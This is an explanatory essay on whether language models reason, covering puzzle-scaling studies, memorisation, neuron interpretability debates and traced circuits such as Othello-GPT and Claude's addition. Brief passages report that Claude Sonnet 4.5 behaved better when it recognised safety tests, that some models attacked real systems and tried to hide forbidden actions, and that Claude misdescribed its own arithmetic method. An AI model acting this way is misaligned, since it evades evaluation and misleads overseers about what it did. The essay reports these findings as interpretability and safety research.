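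A model that has found the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and tested eight recent reasoning models on 1,600 of them. The models have publicly available parameters and are smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model always had either the whole rule or none of it, these two figures would be equal. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. The results lie between these extremes, so the models seem to apply some rules consistently and others only some of the time. Qwen3.5-27B was right 83% of the time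 on puzzles about the centre of something, but only 33% of the time on puzzles about counting.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known test of this kind used longer versions of familiar puzzles. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published tests of reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules stay the same however many disks there are, but the shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking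 blocks.

On all four puzzles, accuracy fell as the problems grew and then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at around eight disks. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest problems, reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty, and both failed on the hardest. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm made no difference. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presents the study as further evidence that even reasoning models cannot reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data.

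Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen argued that the experiments measured the wrong things. River crossings with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds only three people, yet Apple had marked models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long lists of moves short. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

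The objection about impossible crossings was right, and Shojaee and colleagues now restrict that puzzle to fewer than six pairs. Their answer on output limits is also good, because the models failed well within those limits and made their first illegal move early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. A model that only stopped too soon would not have made an illegal move. Lawsen's program test proves little either way, because the standard Tower of Hanoi program appears in many textbooks and a model could have retrieved it.

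An explanation based on small slips fits more of the evidence. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $m$ moves without a mistake with probability

$$P = p^m$$

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk problems, as expected if it got each of the 255 moves right 99.3% of the time. The same accuracy per move would give about 43% for seven disks, 3% for nine and 0.1% for ten, so a small, constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse. It would also explain why the algorithm did not help, since having the procedure does not prevent errors in carrying it out. Apple found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, so random sampling was not the main cause, but a network can make occasional errors without it.

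Slips do not explain all the errors, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. It also solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. This is a specific version of the approximate retrieval idea.

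A replication supports part of Apple's result but weakens this explanation. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed any problem with output length. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Written solutions for 100 pairs must be very rare. But with a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating a short pattern for 197 crossings. The model evidently found this procedure and followed it. A boat for three allows no such pattern and leaves few safe moves. The model's success here depended more on how hard the next step was to find than on the length of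 the solution or the number of published examples.

All these results concern models from 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, again reported a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, and included GPT-5 Pro among its models. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but he gave no measurements. If he is right, the collapse was specific to certain models and their training, not a limit on every system that predicts tokens. It would still be unclear whether the newer models follow the algorithm or have just seen more long solutions. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory obtained results similar to Apple's, told the magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably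 whether or not they call it reasoning.

GPT-5.5 still has trouble with another kind of unfamiliar task. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, at least two people without special training solved each of its 135 environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game based on reflection in which GPT-5.5 correctly named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to make the opposite mistake and act on one wrong theory. People also start by comparing a new game with ones they know, even though this looks like retrieval. The models were weak at testing their ideas and settling on the right one, which is part of reasoning on almost any definition. OpenAI and Anthropic have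 both released newer models since.

### What the training data contribute

Researchers can test whether a model relies on familiar problems by altering them and checking its answers. They can also study the training data to find out how much of it a model can store and which parts affect a given answer.

Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues as evidence that a model can memorise only a limited amount. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, could store about 79 gigabytes. A trillion words of English take up roughly six terabytes, and would not fit even if compressed to a tenth of that size. A model trained on that much text has to keep patterns and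 drop most of the wording. But all the MMLU questions together take up only a few megabytes, so a model could still have memorised a benchmark despite its limited capacity.

Researchers can use influence functions to estimate how much a model's probability for an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of their pretraining data. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type. These documents usually did not contain the answer or the intermediate results, but many showed how to solve that type of problem,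 in a formula or in code.

So these models did depend on similar material, but more on explanations of a method than on the same question with its answer. This is evidence against the idea that they looked up each solution. Kambhampati could reply that a worked method is also a pattern, which the model fills in with new numbers, but that kind of retrieval is hard to distinguish from applying a rule. Researchers still disagree about how far a learned method carries over to new problems. Some older GPT models did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in their training data, which should not happen if they had learned a procedure that works equally well for all numbers.

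Influence functions give only approximate results, and Ruis and colleagues could search only a small part of the training data. A more direct approach is to control everything a model is trained on. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still used the right verb form in new sentences where many words separated the two. The training text contained no such sentences, so the models were extrapolating, and the rule they had learned was based on grammatical structure rather than neighbouring words. Outside researchers cannot run such an experiment on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, because the training data are secret.

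## Why designers cannot read the logic from the model

OpenAI has all of GPT-5.5's training data and parameters, but even its researchers cannot tell just by reading them why the model gave a particular answer. The term "black box" therefore refers only partly to secrecy.

### Three meanings of "black box"

Sometimes the phrase means that a company keeps its model secret. For example, OpenAI has not published the parameters or training data of GPT-5.5. Publishing them would end this kind of opacity.

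"Black box" can also describe a way of examining a model, in which a tester sends prompts and reads the replies. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic uses the term in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) for reading a model's outputs and its written reasoning. The Apple researchers who gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the Tower of Hanoi mostly worked this way, as do Anthropic's staff when they only read transcripts. White-box methods also inspect the model's activations.

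The remaining meaning applies even to people with full access to the model. Anyone can download an open model such as Qwen3-32B, ask it about the promise to the brother, and print every number it computes while producing its reply. The printout explains the reply in one sense, since each number follows from earlier ones by known arithmetic. But it contains no statement like "an injury matters more than a sofa", and nobody knows a reliable way to translate the arithmetic into such statements. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as quoted in the essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models*.

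### Where the opacity comes from

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software. If a benefits office's program refuses a claim, an engineer can find the line that compares the applicant's income with a limit. The developers of a language model write its architecture, its loss function and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. When the model predicts a text about promises badly, that procedure changes billions of parameters slightly and records no reason for any of the changes. If the model learns a rule about promises, that rule exists only as the combined effect of many such changes. Developers could keep a complete log of the training and still not know which rules the model learned.

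The model's size makes it hard to search. At one parameter per second, reading GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take about 5,500 years. Even a computer, which can read them much faster, would not find a passage about promises, because the model uses the same matrices for every topic. Changing one parameter may slightly affect replies about promises, catapults and tax law, by amounts that depend on the other parameters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report from related work at Anthropic that models implement even single facts in a distributed way, but that researchers can interpret how they do it.

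The model's behaviour does not settle the matter either, because a model that has memorised a sum gives the same answer as one that works it out. In the case of the promise, a model might compare how much is at stake for the brother and the stranger, or it might favour whoever mentions a hospital. The replies would look alike until someone mentioned a hospital when little was at stake, such as a stranger who wanted a lift to its gift shop.

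Looking inside the model raises a similar problem, because many sets of parameters compute exactly the same function. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the file changes but every output stays the same. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about $10^{2567}$ equivalent orderings. Researchers who work out what neuron 412 does in one model therefore can't assume that neuron 412 does the same thing in a model trained separately.

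Neurons are still an obvious place to start. In a transformer, a neuron is one unit in the conventional network inside each block, and its activation is a single number. If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could label them all and then study their connections. But some neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. When Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

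### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. Suppose that a network has only two neurons but needs to record three features, "cat", "car" and "boat". It can give them three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

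$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1,\,0), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{boat}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The first number in each pair is neuron 1's activation, and the second is neuron 2's. The network stores several features at once by adding their arrows. It reads a feature by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the results. It then sets any negative reading to zero, a common step in neural networks.

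| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Raw readings for cat, car, boat | After cutting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and boat | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network reads its value correctly as 1. When two are active, it reads each as 0.5, and when all three are active, they cancel out and it reads each as 0. The arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about three inputs out of 10,000. Features interfere much less in a large model than in this example. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 numbers, and a space of that size has many more than 12,288 directions that are nearly at right angles to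 one another.

The network is hard to read because neither neuron stands for a single feature. Neuron 1, for example, is positive for cats and negative for both cars and boats. Rotating all three arrows by the same angle would change every activation in the table but none of the readings, so the division of features among neurons is arbitrary. If real models store features like this, researchers have to find the directions before they can study anything else.

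### Tools for finding the features

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out a network's internal procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, describes what the field has yet to solve. Each of the field's methods recovers something different.

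A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for urgency, for example, they could record the activations for a thousand texts about emergencies and a thousand about trivial requests, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about urgency or about something that goes with it, such as the word "ambulance". However, a probe can detect only what researchers thought to look for, and its success does not show that the model uses the information.

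Sparse dictionaries do not require researchers to choose the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the usual kind, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a long list of directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{minimising} \quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $f_i \ge 0$ is how active that feature is. The first term of the loss penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. A good dictionary for the example above would have three entries even though there are only two neurons. Researchers then look at which texts activate each entry and name it.

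A sparse autoencoder's copy of a model's internal activity is never perfect, and the missing part may matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team writes that it made the copies more accurate without knowing how much a smaller error helped. It had predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use the features to make models forget things also went poorly.

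A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how they affect one another. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show these effects. Researchers replace part of the model with a more readable approximation built from features, run one prompt through it, and draw an arrow wherever one feature contributed to another or to the final answer. For the question about the promise, a graph might show an "emergency" feature adding 0.8 to the score of "help" and a "promise" feature subtracting 0.5 (these numbers are invented). A real graph like this would be some evidence that the model weighs options.

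Each graph covers a single prompt, and a similar prompt may produce a different one. The graphs also leave out how the attention heads choose which tokens to take information from, and they contain error terms wherever the approximation departs from the real model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

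Because a graph describes an approximation, researchers check it with causal interventions on the original model. They might weaken the activations for "emergency" and see whether the advice shifts towards the brother. This gives stronger evidence than a probe because it can show that the activations affect the answer. But it does not reveal the steps between the activations and the answer, and a large change can put the network in a state that no real text would produce. Removing one part may also remove information that later parts need, a problem that affected Studdiford and Lupyan's experiments with attention heads.

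A newer method describes a model's activations in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain information about the vector, and the descriptions became more informative as training went on. However, the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward accuracy or readability, so a fluent description could mislead a reader, as a model's ordinary explanations can. The researchers used other methods to check the conclusions they drew from the descriptions.

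### The claim that networks are already clean

Sparse dictionaries are worth the trouble only if neurons are tangled. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly not tangled, though he calls this a working hypothesis. He had worked on some of the research that convinced people of the opposite, including the OpenAI project that found few interpretable neurons.

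Cammarata argues in part that researchers misread the original evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report: it responds to a V shape they share.

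Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but he found that 99–100% were after retraining. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones merged related things, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had several neurons. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things.

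Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate poles. He thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, have grown by what he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

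These percentages depend on what counts as one job. The neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. A lenient rater could count all of these as one job, while a strict rater could count several. If any chain of associations is enough to make two uses related, almost every neuron would pass the test. Cammarata acknowledges that the number changes with these choices and advises readers not to rely on it too heavily.

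Predictions are a better test than labels, and a follow-up from Goodfire provides some. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, called experts. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. When it used a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

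This is evidence that many neurons have describable roles, but the tests are not conclusive. Random text is an easy comparison because most passages clearly don't fit a description such as "fires on Colorado". Passages about Utah would be a harder test. An average loss can also hide large effects on a few important tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team, for instance, tripled a base model's exam accuracy by replacing fewer than 4% of its tokens. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

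The Goodfire study's figure for switching off weak activations may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with about 7.8% in the Goodfire study. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person tracing one prediction has more neurons to follow as models grow.

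Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, also found neurons easier to interpret than earlier research had assumed. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some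 readers had taken his claims too far, and he thinks it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because the first is the share of parts that a person can label and the second is a judgement about how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Someone could identify every component on a circuit board without knowing what the device does. In the promise example, researchers might find clear neurons for "promise", "brother" and "hospital" and still not know whether the network compared the two obligations or just tends to write "help" when "hospital" appears. If Cammarata is right, they could start on that question without first training a dictionary, which would save much work and remove one source of error. They would still have to trace how thousands of neurons act together. Potts's objection is therefore fair,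 although "hunch" understates the value of the follow-up experiments.

### Why two laboratories changed course

By the time Cammarata's essay appeared, Google DeepMind's team had already given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda and his colleagues announced the change in December 2025. They write that near-complete explanations of a network still feel far out of reach, and that the useful results so far came from a very incomplete understanding. They had also found it easy to fool themselves about their progress. The team now picks practical problems and measures its work by "proxy tasks", tests with a clear result that should improve only if the research is helping.

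Their main example is a problem Anthropic faced with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of the model. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

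Nanda now expects much less from the field than he once did. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking. In its announcement, the team is more cautious, saying that ambitious approaches might work with more time and investment. One reader objected in a comment that important discoveries seldom come from research chosen for its expected impact, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work that way. The objection has some force, since nobody can say in advance which basic discovery would make networks readable, but it does not show that present methods are close to such a discovery.

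Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, and Lindsey explained it in December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than any failure of the earlier approach. The company expects that as models do more of their work internally, reading what they write will reveal less about them. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

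In these investigations, researchers study narrower questions than how the whole network works, such as which part of the context led a model to take a particular action. Whether a promise influenced one reply is a similarly narrow question. Researchers can try to answer it by finding the activations that represent the promise and changing them, even if they cannot explain most of the rest of the network.

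## What has been found inside the models

Researchers have traced several short computations inside language models from question to answer. Some of the clearest results come from small models built for the purpose, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained and what a correct procedure would look like.

### A board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Players therefore need to know the colours of the discs to find a legal move, but a game record lists only the squares they chose.

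Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such records of random legal games. They did not tell it the rules or the layout of the board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four opening moves. This copy still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time in games it could not have seen.

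The researchers hypothesized that the model kept track of the board. They trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. In the seventh of the model's eight layers, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The activations therefore contained information about the state of the board, but the model might not have been using it.

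To find out, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a white disc turned black. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves included. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result matters more because the model could not have learned from examples which moves go with an impossible board, so it must have some way of working out moves from the board it represents.

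Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read the board, so the probes might have computed part of the board state themselves instead of finding it in the model. Neel Nanda and others largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Simple linear probes could read these categories with over 99% accuracy, and adding or subtracting vectors inside the model was enough to control its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also found the board layout in seven language models that they trained on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

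The model works out the state of the board less neatly than a programmer might. A programmer might write one procedure that, for any move, follows every line from the new disc until it reaches another disc of the same colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that follows a much narrower rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule covers part of one row, and it can be wrong because it ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4.

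To see how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues trained decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activation. In one later layer, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the moves their rules describe, but the model can often predict those moves without them. The researchers also cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which do not fit this description of local rules.

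The transformer's architecture may explain some of this untidiness. A person following a 40-move game can update the board 40 times in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and doesn't write down the board as it goes, so it has to do much of this work in parallel. Many overlapping rules may suit such a network better than the programmer's procedure.

A model can represent the state of a game and use it to predict moves without having a concept of the board that it readily applies to other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers gave models trained on Othello a little further training on new tasks whose answers depended on the board. A model that relied on the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position. The models seldom did so, even though nearly all the moves they predicted in Othello itself were legal.

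### From a shortcut to a procedure

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer to find the value of a variable in a program, a task with a clear general solution. In "b = 8, q = b, z = q", for example, the value of z is 8. The full programs had 17 lines, and the model had to follow a chain of up to four assignments while ignoring irrelevant ones.

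The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to favour numbers from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains often started there. Much later in training, its accuracy rose to over 99.9% on new programs, wherever the answer appeared.

To test whether the model had learned to follow the chain, the researchers made an altered version of each program with a different starting number, such as 3 instead of 8. They ran the model on both versions, then replaced the activations at one token and layer in the original run with those from the altered run. If the model's answer changed to 3, those activations had been carrying the value. The researchers traced the number from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and then to the question. One attention head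 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses an operation instead of having a separate rule for each step.

Wu and colleagues also found that the model kept numbers and variable names in separate parts of its activations. Changing only the number part had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and changing only the name part did so in 87%. This is close to what Shea means by content-general computation, since the model can apply the same procedure to different names and values.

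The model kept the earlier shortcut, however. When the answer was on the first line, the model still often sent it straight to the end of the program without following the chain. If the shortcut would have given the wrong answer, the general procedure overrode it. A model that uses a shortcut on one problem may therefore still have a general procedure for others.

Some of the model's procedure remains unexplained. In programs with four steps, the researchers could not trace the number through the model after the second step, although the model still answered correctly. They trained and tested it only on chains of up to four steps, so it is unclear whether it could follow longer ones.

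### When knowledge interferes with logic

Ordinary language models learn from much messier text. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a general logical procedure in GPT-2 Medium, which had no special training in logic. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and measured how much more strongly it predicted C than B.

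Early parts of the network favour B, because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Some attention heads detect that B occurs twice, and a later head suppresses it. Other heads then carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the more probable answer. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the second B with a new letter, which breaks the argument, and tracing how the activations changed. They also found that averaging out the activity of the heads in this circuit lowered the model's preference for C, while keeping only those heads fully restored it.

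The circuit worked with any letters or numbers. It was still necessary when the researchers used words, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." But when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit alone could not restore the model's full performance. Other heads, which seemed to carry knowledge about the world, also influenced the answer. Replacing the subject, such as "pilots", should not affect whether the model prefers the valid answer, "blond", to "people". With letters, it had almost no effect on average, but with words it substantially reduced the preference for the valid answer.

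The model therefore has a procedure that works across different subjects, but what it knows about a subject can interfere with the result. This may explain the belief bias that Lampinen and colleagues found in models' answers. Larger and newer models also show this bias. Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters, correctly completed all the arguments with letters, but only 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 100%, 99% and 90% on the same three types of argument.

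Even without this interference, suppressing a repeated word is not the same as understanding a rule of logic. A system that did only this would also choose C after "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", although that conclusion does not follow. The procedure applies across subjects but works for only some types of valid argument. Kim and colleagues found that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four valid types on which GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60%, but the model scored below 10% on some others.

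### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for similar steps in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, they gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

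Their attribution graph contained the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with those for "capital" to favour "Austin". The researchers then tested this route in the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

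In the most informative test, researchers left "Dallas" in the text but replaced the model's activations for "Texas" with those for "California", found using a question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that the answer to questions about Dallas and capitals is Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. The replacement also worked for some places that were not US states, though it sometimes had to be stronger.

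The graph also contained a more direct route to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both a memorised shortcut and the two-step route. The experiment does not show how much each route contributes to similar questions.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to write a rhyming couplet. They expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second.

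Researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model more likely to end the line with "habit", and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The same intervention had no effect at other tokens. In another poem, about moonlight, they activated the features for "green" at the line break, and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the researchers' chosen word 70% of the time.

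The model can thus choose a word several tokens ahead and then pick earlier words that lead to it. This is compatible with writing one token at a time, since the loop determines only when each token appears. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the relevant features.

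### Two routes to a sum

For the addition 36 + 59, the researchers found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied with the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, but the graph for the model's original answer contained the two parallel routes instead. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate part of its training.

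The feature for adding 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a memorised table, but the model uses that entry in very different contexts. The feature was active when the model predicted the end of an astronomical observation and when it predicted the year in an academic citation. For the citation, the model had to add a journal's volume number, 36, to the year before the journal's founding, 1959, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In another case, the model used the result of 4 + 5 as a step in calculating (4 + 5) × 3.

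These features are therefore more flexible than a list of memorised sums, even though each handles only certain digits. People also memorise the sums of single digits and use them in longer calculations. How the model detects that a citation or a table requires addition remains unexplained. The study mainly covered numbers with one or two digits, so it does not show that the method works for much longer ones.

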